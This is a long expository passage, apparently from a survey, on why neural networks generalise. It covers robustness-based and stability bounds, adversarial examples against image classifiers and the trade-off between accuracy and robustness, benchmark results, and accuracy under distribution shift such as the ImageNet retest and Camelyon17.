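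To fix this, they give each cell its own εᵢ and average these values, weighted by the share of training cases in each cell. If 2% of the training cases lie in mixed cells, the average is 0.02 instead of 1. For right-or-wrong losses, this matches a relaxation in the original paper called "pseudo-robustness", which lets the condition fail for some training cases and adds their share, times M, to the bound. Pseudo-robustness also helps when inputs are unbounded, because finitely many small cells cannot cover them. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses it for this purpose and also assumes that inputs outside a bounded region are rare.

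Researchers disagree about whether these refinements make the approach useful for large networks. Than and colleagues report that two of their bounds are often informative for networks trained on ImageNet. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) list bounds based on a partition of the input space as computable but vacuous, citing a later paper by Than and Phan. Instead of using a partition, they train a simpler model for which tight guarantees exist, then count how often it disagrees with the original network on unlabelled cases from the same source. If the simpler model errs on at most 5% of cases and the two disagree on at most 3%, the original network errs on at most 8%. This guarantee requires no condition on how the network treats similar inputs, so one can certify good generalisation without first establishing local robustness.

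### Weak robustness

Everything so far runs from local robustness to a small gap. The reverse fails for any number of cells that would make the bound useful. Consider a program that adds up the brightness values of all the pixels and answers "3" if the total is even and "8" if it is odd. It ignores its training data, so its training error and expected error differ only by sampling noise. But making one pixel one level brighter always changes its answer, so a cell that contains a training image of a 3 and its slightly brighter copy has ε = 1. This program has almost no generalisation gap and no local robustness. (It is also wrong about 90% of the time.)

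For the converse, Xu and Mannor therefore use another definition and consider what happens as the training set grows without limit. Let fₙ be the classifier learned from the first n training cases. The algorithm generalises if the expected error of fₙ is, in the limit, no higher than its training error. It is weakly robust if for each n there is a set Dₙ, whose members are collections of n possible test cases, with two properties:

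- The probability that n fresh cases from the source form a collection in Dₙ tends to 1.
- Even on the worst collection in Dₙ, the average loss of fₙ is, in the limit, no higher than its training error.

In symbols, the second property is lim sup max over t in Dₙ of [L(fₙ, t) − L(fₙ, s)] ≤ 0, where L is average loss, s is the training set and t is a test collection. The theorem is that an algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust.

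To see why weak robustness is sufficient, suppose that n is large enough for a fresh collection to fall in Dₙ with probability 99%, and that the average loss on every collection in Dₙ is at most 0.02 above the training error. In the remaining 1% of draws, the average loss is at most M. If M = 1, the expected error is at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 above the training error. The 0.02 gap and the 1% probability both shrink towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm generalises.

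For the other direction, suppose the algorithm generalises. For a small tolerance τ, let Dₙ contain every collection on which the average loss of fₙ is less than τ above its training error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss on many fresh cases is close to the expected error. For 10,000 cases and losses between 0 and 1, the two differ by less than 0.014 with 95% probability. Because the algorithm generalises, the expected error is not much above the training error, so a fresh collection almost always belongs to Dₙ. Letting τ shrink slowly enough as n grows gives both properties. Xu and Mannor prove this step by contradiction, but they construct Dₙ in essentially the same way.

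### What the theorem requires of a classifier

The second half of the proof makes the theorem look less surprising. It defines Dₙ as the set of test collections on which the classifier does about as well as in training, and such collections are typical if the classifier generalises. The definition of weak robustness allows this because Dₙ may depend on the learned classifier, whereas the cells in the definition of local robustness may not depend on the training data. Weak robustness is therefore close to a restatement of generalisation, with the law of large numbers connecting the two.

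Xu and Mannor go further and conclude that robustness is "an essential property needed for a learning algorithm to work". This is correct for weak robustness, but the definition of weak robustness no longer includes similarity, which made local robustness a condition about tolerating new information. The even-or-odd program is weakly robust because its error rate is about 90% both in training and on nearly every large test collection.

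Weak robustness also concerns averages over whole collections, so a classifier can fail badly on 50 unusual images out of 10,000 without its average loss rising by more than half a percentage point. It can also be weakly robust and still fail on images altered to cause errors, if the source almost never produces such images.

The most important limit for novel inputs is that the test collections come from the same source as the training data. In the example of 7s on lined paper, a classifier that relies on the lines is weakly robust as long as the source keeps producing lined 7s. A collection of 7s on blank paper would reveal this reliance, but Dₙ can leave that collection out because its probability under the old source is negligible.

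Xu and Mannor list "mismatched datasets" as a topic for future research and conjecture that if the test source differs slightly from the training source, a bound like their first one holds with an extra term for the size of the difference. Their proof suggests one such term. If cell i has probability pᵢ under the old source and qᵢ under the new one, the total mismatch grows by at most Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. A new scanner that only moves images within their cells adds nothing, so local robustness protects against that change. But if the scanner moves 30% of the images into cells that had zero probability under the old source, the extra term is 0.6 times M, however small ε is. Weak robustness offers no comparable protection, because it doesn't define cells within which changes are harmless.

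### Stability under changes to the training data

Stability, the older idea that Xu and Mannor distinguish from local robustness, also bounds the gap. A learning algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training case changes the loss of the learned rule by at most β on every possible case.

Kawaguchi and colleagues quote the standard guarantee, due to Bousquet and Elisseeff, that with probability at least 1 − δ the expected error exceeds the training error by at most

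2β + (4nβ + M) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This bound is useful when β falls in proportion to 1/n. With β = 1/n and the earlier values of n, M and δ, it is about 0.02, compared with 0.12 from 1,000 cells. The bound does not contain K, so it does not depend directly on the number of pixels.

The memorising program from the first section shows why the definition has to cover every case. Removing one image from its training data changes its answers on only that image, out of roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. But on that image it goes from always right to right one time in ten, so β is at least 0.9 and the guarantee is worthless. The program isn't locally robust in any useful sense either, since it guesses on an image that differs from a training image by one pixel.

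In other cases, an algorithm has only one of the two properties, stability or robustness. The even-or-odd program is perfectly stable, with β = 0, because its rule does not depend on the training data, but it has no useful local robustness. Kawaguchi and colleagues cite the Lasso as an algorithm that is robust but not stable. When two features carry almost the same information, removing a single training case can switch which one the Lasso keeps, but either rule gives similar inputs similar losses.

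They also describe a regression method whose stability constant grows with the square of the largest possible target value. Rare outliers can make that constant large even when nearly all the data lie close to a line. The cell-based bound is tighter in that case because the data occupy few cells.

Each property is thus sufficient for generalisation under its own conditions, and the examples show that neither implies the other. Stability has even less to do with novel inputs, since it does not constrain how a fixed rule responds when an input changes.

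### Fragile measures

A bound can be valid without explaining why a network generalises. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many quantities used to predict or explain the generalisation of trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to the training procedure alter them drastically but barely change the network's test error.

One of their tests uses the path norm, which combines the sizes of the weights along every route from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With a common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another optimiser, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they cut Adam's learning rate to a tenth, the path norm started between 10⁵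 and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. Anyone using the path norm to explain the effect of more data would therefore have reached different conclusions from these networks, even though their test errors were similar.

A measure can also be too insensitive to differences between datasets. Zhang and Louis examined one from the PAC-Bayes family, which penalises trained weights for moving far from a starting distribution. It changed less with the training settings, but took nearly the same values for digits, clothing and the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks' error rates differed clearly. A different PAC-Bayes bound ranked the three datasets correctly. It uses the probability that randomly chosen weights fit the training data. That probability does not depend on the optimiser, so the bound cannot account for any effect of the training procedure on generalisation.

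Their main experiments do not include cell-based bounds, but a similar problem affects Xu and Mannor's treatment of neural networks. For a network of d layers they obtain ε = αᵈβᵈγ, where γ is the cell width, β here limits the slope of each unit's response, and α limits the summed weights entering any unit. Take a two-layer network with β = 1 and sums of 2 in both layers, so that α² = 4. If the units use ReLU, a common response that passes positive values through and sets negative ones to zero, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second layer's leaves every output unchanged. But α is now 4 and α² is 16, so the guaranteed ε is four times as large for the same classifier. The smallest ε that would satisfy the definition has not changed, because it depends only on the losses. Finding it directly would require checking every possible image in each occupied cell, so people estimate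 it from the weights instead.

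## Small changes chosen to cause errors

Weak robustness does not rule out failures on images that someone has altered to cause errors. Nearly every image can be altered slightly so that an ordinary image classifier gets it wrong, even if the classifier is very accurate on unaltered images. These classifiers are the clearest counterexample to the claim that a predictor that generalises must have every kind of robustness.

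### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although the right answer is unchanged. Most experiments limit how much any single brightness value may change. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit for the CIFAR-10 photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031, a change people can hardly see. Other experiments limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

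Robust accuracy is the share of cases from the source that a classifier gets right under every allowed change, and the remaining share is the robust error. Leaving the input alone is an allowed change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. Nobody can try every change to a photograph, so researchers search for one that causes an error and count the image as robust if the search fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better search may lower it.

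RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes one ordinarily trained network for comparison. It classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0.0%. Even if it fits its training photographs perfectly, its generalisation gap is only 5.22 points, so it generalises well by the usual standard despite having no adversarial robustness. This is possible because, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarial examples don't conflict with ordinary generalisation as long as their total probability under the source is small.

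### Ten thousand weak features

Even a network that has learned well may lack robustness. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a source of data for which no network can be both accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other features, say 10,000 of them, are only weakly related to the label, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

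A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses the sign of this average as its prediction is right about 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can move every feature by up to 0.06 can shift each weak feature against the label, which changes the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. The classifier is then right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign doesn't change. If the 0.06 moves go in random directions instead, they nearly cancel, and the average shifts by only about 0.0006.

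| Classifier | Unaltered | Moves of 0.06 against the label | Moves of 0.06 in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every classifier. If the strong feature agrees with the label with probability p, and the adversary can move each feature by twice the weak features' mean, then any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

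To see why, take the classifier with 99% accuracy. In 5% of natural cases the strong feature is wrong and only the weak ones indicate the label. An overall error of 1% allows the classifier to miss at most a fifth of these cases, so it must follow the weak features in the other four fifths. Now consider a case in which the strong feature is right, and let the adversary reverse the weak ones. The result has exactly the same distribution as the natural cases with a wrong strong feature, except that the label is the opposite one. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of these altered cases right, and they make up 95% of the total, which gives 19%. (Spending the permitted errors elsewhere only lowers this figure.)

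In this model, a classifier with high accuracy on natural cases cannot be adversarially robust. More data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly.

Adversarial training can still produce the robust classifier. It repeatedly searches for the worst allowed change to each training case and adjusts the classifier to reduce the loss on the altered cases. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method achieves over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Training the same method adversarially produces a classifier that relies on the strong feature instead, and both its accuracies equal p.

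### Predictive features in real photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain features like the weak ones in the model above. In their terms, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. They call useful features that are not robustly useful "non-robust". The weak features in the model are non-robust because an adversary can turn each one's average from 0.03 to −0.03. The strong feature is robustly useful because its average falls only from 0.90 to 0.84.

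Their main experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They took each CIFAR-10 training photograph, picked a class at random, changed the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. To a person the altered photographs look mislabelled, because a dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. A new network trained only on these photographs correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

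Part of the 63.3% accuracy could have come from visible features, because the changes might have made these features agree slightly with the new labels. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found it was small. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that excludes this explanation, in which the new labels followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible features would then call real dogs cats, which would lower its test accuracy. The network still reached 43.7%. On a selection of ImageNet classes, accuracy was 87.9% when the new labels were chosen at random and 64.4% when they followed the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for the original data.

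In the reverse experiment, they started from unrelated photographs and built images that matched the originals only in the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with considerable robust accuracy. A classifier trained on images built from an ordinary network's features had almost none. The fragility therefore comes at least partly from the training data.

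Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features, and that one can't learn a good classifier from those. Non-robust features may also be less alien to people than the experiment suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that they are more than overfitting, and describes a test in which people guessed which label a computer had given each adversarial image and did well above chance for most of the images.

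Like the lined paper behind the 7s, non-robust features predict the label as long as the images come from the same source, but not when someone deliberately alters the photographs.

### The amount of data

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness persists with unlimited data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a different model, in which a classifier can be both accurate and robust but takes more data to learn than one that is only accurate. Two classes have centres θ and −θ in a space of d features, and each case is its class's centre plus random noise. The noise is small enough that one labelled case is, with high probability, enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If an adversary can change each feature by up to ε, the number of cases needed to keep the error that low grows roughly as ε²√d. At a fixed ε, a hundred times as many features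 require about ten times as many cases.

The reason is similar to why chosen and random moves differ in the table above. A classifier learned from one case has weights that are mostly noise. The effects of this noise largely cancel on an ordinary new case, but an adversary can push every feature against its weight so that they add up. With more training cases, the noise in the weights averages out, and the adversary has less to exploit.

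Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly even under attack. On test images, its ordinary accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, was 47%. Robust accuracy was therefore about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. On MNIST, the same approach reached around 90% robust accuracy with a small gap. They attribute this partly to MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels, because a network can remove a moderate change completely by rounding each pixel to black or white. Adding such a step greatly reduced the data needed for MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

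Later work disputed what kind of data is needed. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether the answer changes when the input does. Only the accuracy part needs labels, so plentiful unlabelled photographs can improve stability. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), however, cites a proof that more training data can widen the gap in ordinary performance between a robust model and a standard one.

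Training for robustness can also improve ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this when training data were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, where it is sensible to assume that small changes to an image don't change the digit. The benefit shrank as they added data, and adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy when they used the full training sets.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the trade-off is not inherent in standard image collections. If allowed changes could turn a cat photograph and a dog photograph into the same image, no classifier could be robust on both. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, taking distance as the largest difference in any one brightness value. Because both images can be changed, this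 distance must exceed twice the allowed change to ensure that they cannot become the same image.

| Image collection | Twice the allowed change | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

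Every distance is more than twice the allowed change if we exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues then prove that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands every change up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat images and at least 2r from images of other classes. After a change of at most r, it is still within r of the cat images and at least r from the others, so the classifier still labels it "cat".

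The theorem covers all the images that the source could produce, but the measurements were made only on the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets. The difference is more serious than that suggests, because data from the model with 10,000 weak features would easily pass the same check. With so many noisy features, two cases almost always differ greatly in at least one of them. Among 50,000 cases drawn from that model, the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, and the check requires only 0.12. Yet the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust for that model, because the two classes overlap in the full distribution.

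So the measurements refute one explanation of the trade-off, that standard collections are full of nearly identical images with different labels. The classes might still overlap in the source. People's ability to recognise altered photographs is perhaps better evidence that the classes don't overlap much. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

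Yang and colleagues also have evidence that training methods cause part of the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. The three most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods and raised both their ordinary and their robust test accuracy. Both could not have improved if the data alone fixed the trade-off and these networks had already reached its limit.

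### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Both accuracies have risen considerably since the early experiments. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 network from 2018 has an ordinary accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top network in April 2026, published in 2024, has an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The next entry originally had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but a more suitable search for harmful changes reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading network on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of only 75.22% and a robust accuracy of only 42.66%.

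The best robust network on CIFAR-10 is thus about one point less accurate than the leaderboard's ordinary network. This comparison favours the robust network, because the ordinary one is smaller and was not trained on synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On CIFAR-10, under the 8/255 limit, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on average. The difference was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, where the allowed change was half as large. When only exact matches of design were counted, the differences were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

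Robustness on these benchmarks still comes with a loss of accuracy in almost every case. Only two of the 186 models were more accurate than the ordinary network matched to them, each by about 0.4 points. The averages include old and weak models, so they measure how much accuracy published methods lose, but not how much of that loss is unavoidable. But the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% ordinary accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier had reached 99.5%.

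### Random changes

Robust accuracy depends on the worst change to each image, however rarely that change would happen by accident. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also measured how often a classifier keeps its correct answer when every brightness value changes at random, up to a fixed limit. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The columns for random changes include only images that the network classified correctly before the change.

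| Training | Unaltered | Worst change | Random, up to 0.03 | Random, up to 0.08 | Random, up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| With random changes | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |

For the ordinary network, a small change that causes an error exists for practically every photograph, but a random change of up to 0.03 hardly ever causes one. The model with 10,000 weak features behaves the same way, because chosen changes to the features add up while random ones cancel out. Good generalisation does not guarantee robustness even to random changes. A random change of up to 0.12 makes the ordinary network wrong more than half the time on photographs it had classified correctly.

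Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually protects better against random changes than training designed for them. That conclusion depends on leaving out the photographs that each network misclassifies before any change, and the adversarially trained network misclassifies more of these. Multiplying each network's result by its accuracy on unaltered photographs gives a rough overall figure. For random changes of up to 0.03, it is 92.6% for the ordinary network, 93.3% for the one trained with random changes, and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. At 0.08, the figures are 72.3%, 85.6% and 82.1%. Adversarial training gives the best result of the three only at 0.12. Someone who expects small accidental noise and no adversary would therefore do better with one of the other networks.

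### Ignoring a change that matters

A classifier can also fail by keeping its answer when the answer should change. If someone closes the open top of a handwritten 4, people may read the result as a 9, and a classifier that still answers "4" has missed a relevant change. Jacobsen and colleagues named this failure excessive invariance in 2018, and its extreme case is a classifier that answers "3" to every input.

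Robust accuracy cannot be used to detect this problem because it counts the original label as correct after every allowed change. If closing the top of the 4 is within the limit, the classifier must still answer "4" to count as robust. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that networks trained to withstand changes to digits, including some with a mathematical guarantee, kept their original answers even when the changes made people read the digits differently. Defending against ordinary adversarial examples made this opposite failure worse.

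The limit on the size of a change can be set too large. Yang and colleagues found that the two closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so the image halfway between them differs from each by about 0.37. This causes no conflict with a limit of 0.1, but with a limit of 0.4 a classifier would have to give the halfway image both labels to be robust on both originals.

The correct label for an input can also depend on how the input was produced. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an adversary can take a case with label +1 and a correct strong feature, and reverse the weak features so that they average −0.03. The robust classifier, which uses only the strong feature, still outputs +1, and this is correct because the adversary's changes don't alter the label. But if the same values had occurred naturally, the odds would be about 3.5 million to one that the label was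 −1. Natural cases like this, in which the strong feature is wrong, are the 5% that the robust classifier misclassifies.

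## Accuracy when conditions differ from training

A new scanner, hospital or season changes the source of all the images at once, usually without anyone targeting the classifier's weaknesses, whereas an adversary picks the worst change for each image separately. The relevant measure for a new source is average accuracy on its images, and how far accuracy falls depends on what changed.

### Changes in inputs, proportions and labels

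A source is a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs and labels. It can be split into P(x), the mix of inputs, and P(y|x), the label probabilities for a given input, or into P(y), the class proportions, and P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class. Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x), prior probability shift (also called label shift) changes P(y) but not P(x|y), and concept shift changes P(y|x). The eye-disease model that failed in Thai clinics encountered covariate shift, because the poor light altered the photographs but not which patients were ill.

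The categories overlap. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish only 1s from 7s, and people write 90% of the 7s and 10% of the 1s with the same long-stroked shape. If the two digits are equally common, this shape has a 90% probability of being a 7. In a district with twenty 1s for every 7, people write each digit as before, but the probability falls to 31%. The change in class proportions has therefore also changed P(y|x). A classifier that reads the shape as 7 and everything else as 1 is still 90% accurate, but always answering "1" would now be 95% accurate.

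The three kinds of shift also have different remedies. Under label shift, someone who knows the new class proportions can correct the model's predicted probabilities without relabelling any data. Under covariate shift, the old labels remain valid, but there may be few or none for the inputs that have become common. Under concept shift, some of the old labels would be wrong in the new source, so collecting more labels from the old source would not help.

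### A bound on the error in a new source

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one source can do well on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on some users' email and then given to a new user. For problems with two classes, they proved that every classifier h in a chosen set H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

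Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the expected errors of a classifier h on the training source S and the target source T. The distance term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between S and T in how often two classifiers from H disagree. The last term, λ, is the smallest total error on the two sources, ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), that any single classifier h* in H achieves.

The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong about a target case, either h* is wrong about it or h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree in T. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in S by at most ½ d(S, T). When they disagree in S, one of them must be wrong, so the rate in S is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

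Ordinary learning keeps ε_S(h) small, and a held-out test set measures it. One can estimate the distance without labels by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This classifier must be able to pick out any region where two members of H disagree. Half the distance is 1 minus the sum of the best such classifier's error rates on old and new inputs, so the distance is small when the two sources are hard to tell apart. If that classifier misclassifies 45% of the old images and 45% of the new ones, half the distance is 0.10. With a source error of 1% and λ = 0.02, the target error is then at most 13%.

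That calculation ignores sampling error. With m unlabelled cases from each source, the bound must be increased by 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), where v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible its classifiers are. For v = 1,000, m = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the increase is about 2, which makes the guarantee worthless. With ten million cases from each source, it falls to about 0.23.

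The distance can also be large when the shift is harmless. If the new scanner adds a faint mark to one corner of each image, a flexible classifier can separate old images from new ones perfectly. Half the distance is then 1, even if the digit reader ignores the corner.

Estimating λ requires labels from the target, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as the part of the bound that reflects the problem's inherent difficulty. Suppose the two sources contain identical inputs but opposite labels. The distance is zero, but a classifier that is perfect in S is wrong about everything in T. The bound allows for this because λ is 1, since a classifier gets every input right in one source and wrong in the other. Ben-David and colleagues therefore stress that their guarantee is relative to the best joint classifier. The labelling rule may differ between the sources, but some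 rule in H must work well in both.

A few labelled target cases can help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a learner that minimises α times its target error plus (1 − α) times its source error. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). With the values above and α = 0.75, this bound is 0.03, but the new conditions are no longer entirely novel because the learner has seen cases from them.

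### A classifier that reads the background

Suppose two sources of photographs each contain equal numbers of cows and camels. In the old source, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. In the new source, both figures are only 10%. One classifier answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. Another uses the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time in both sources, whatever the background.

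| | Old source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the background classifier | 95% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the shape classifier | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs on which the two disagree | 14% | 82% |

The background classifier generalises within its old source, as does a digit reader that relies on lined paper. When the two classifiers disagree in the old source, the background classifier is right about 68% of the time, so even a learner that made the best possible use of both features would follow the background.

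If H contains only these two classifiers, half the distance in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.82 − 0.14 = 0.68. The shape classifier has the smallest total error, 0.10 + 0.10, so λ is 0.20. For the background classifier, the bound is 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, and its true error in the new source is 0.90. For the shape classifier, the bound is 0.98, but the true error is 0.10. The last two terms are the same for every classifier in H, so ranking classifiers by the bound is the same as ranking them by source error, which gives the wrong order here.

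Whether this is a covariate shift depends on how one describes the input. It is one if the input is the whole photograph, because a person would give each photograph the same label in both sources and only the mix of photographs has changed. But a learner that has reduced each photograph to a background and a rough estimate of shape faces a concept shift, because the probability that a cow-like shape on sand is a cow rises from 32% to 99%.

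### Underspecification

In the example, the old data favour the wrong feature. Training data can also favour neither feature, as with the 7s on lined paper. Researchers call it underspecification when several rules do equally well on the training source but behave differently elsewhere. The rule learned then depends on the learning method's inductive bias or on chance, for instance a network's random starting weights.

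Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients. Classifiers decide whether a small patch contains tumour tissue, and the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and stained and scanned its slides differently. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many networks on these data. Networks with 95% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the test images. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this spread, so random starting weights cannot fully explain it. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably.

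A hospital that chose among these networks by held-out accuracy could not have known which kind it had bought. Results on other data sets look much more orderly.

### The ImageNet retest

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues published the new test photographs that Rohlfs later used in his survey. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the original team had used, with similar upload dates and the same labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 images from its original source. Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

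Recht and colleagues considered three causes of the lower accuracy on the new images. Sampling error was too small to explain it, since with 10,000 images it is at most about one point either way at 95% confidence. If a decade of researchers had tuned their models to the old test images, newer models should have gained little on the new ones. But accuracy on the new ImageNet images was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the two sets of images. When the team kept only the easiest candidate images, the models recovered almost exactly their original accuracies.

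This counts against Rohlfs's interpretation of the drops as overfitting, at least to the old test images. It also suggests that small details in how people select photographs can lower a classifier's accuracy by ten points. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that much of the drop came from the attempt to match the difficulty of the two sets, which left the new photographs harder for reasons that had little to do with novelty. The sets were matched on how often human annotators agreed that an image showed its class. With few annotators per image this measure is noisy, and noise can make two groups of images look equally clear when one is harder. After the researchers took new measurements and corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

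### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues then tested whether the regular pattern in the retest held for larger changes. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They first converted each accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 50% became 0, 84% about 1 and 97.7% about 2. The points often lay close to a straight line. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy, on this scale, that the line accounts for.

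| Training data | What changed in the test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Repeated collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet photographs | Repeated collection | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

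Training a model for longer, using more data from the same source or changing its size moved it along the line relating in-distribution and shifted accuracy, but not off it. For these shifts, improving in-distribution accuracy reliably improved accuracy on the shifted data. This is probably the best experimental support for the idea that generalising well makes a model robust.

The support is limited in two ways. A linear relationship means that better models keep their advantage under shift, but nearly all models still lose accuracy, and the best ImageNet model in the retest lost 10.7 points. The relationship also depends on the shift, and it broke down for Camelyon17, for one version of the wildlife data and for some artificial changes such as random noise added to CIFAR-10. The cow and camel classifiers would break it too, because switching from shape to background raises in-distribution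 accuracy from 90% to 95% but lowers shifted accuracy from 90% to 10%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relationship can even reverse when training labels are noisy and there are many nuisance features.

In *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested 3,000 vision transformers, a common type of image network, on eight altered or unusual versions of ImageNet. Within groups of designs, in-distribution accuracy varied by only 1.39 percentage points on average, while out-of-distribution accuracy varied by 3.80 points on average and by up to 11.85 points for one shift. They conclude that in-distribution accuracy is not a very good indicator of out-of-distribution accuracy.

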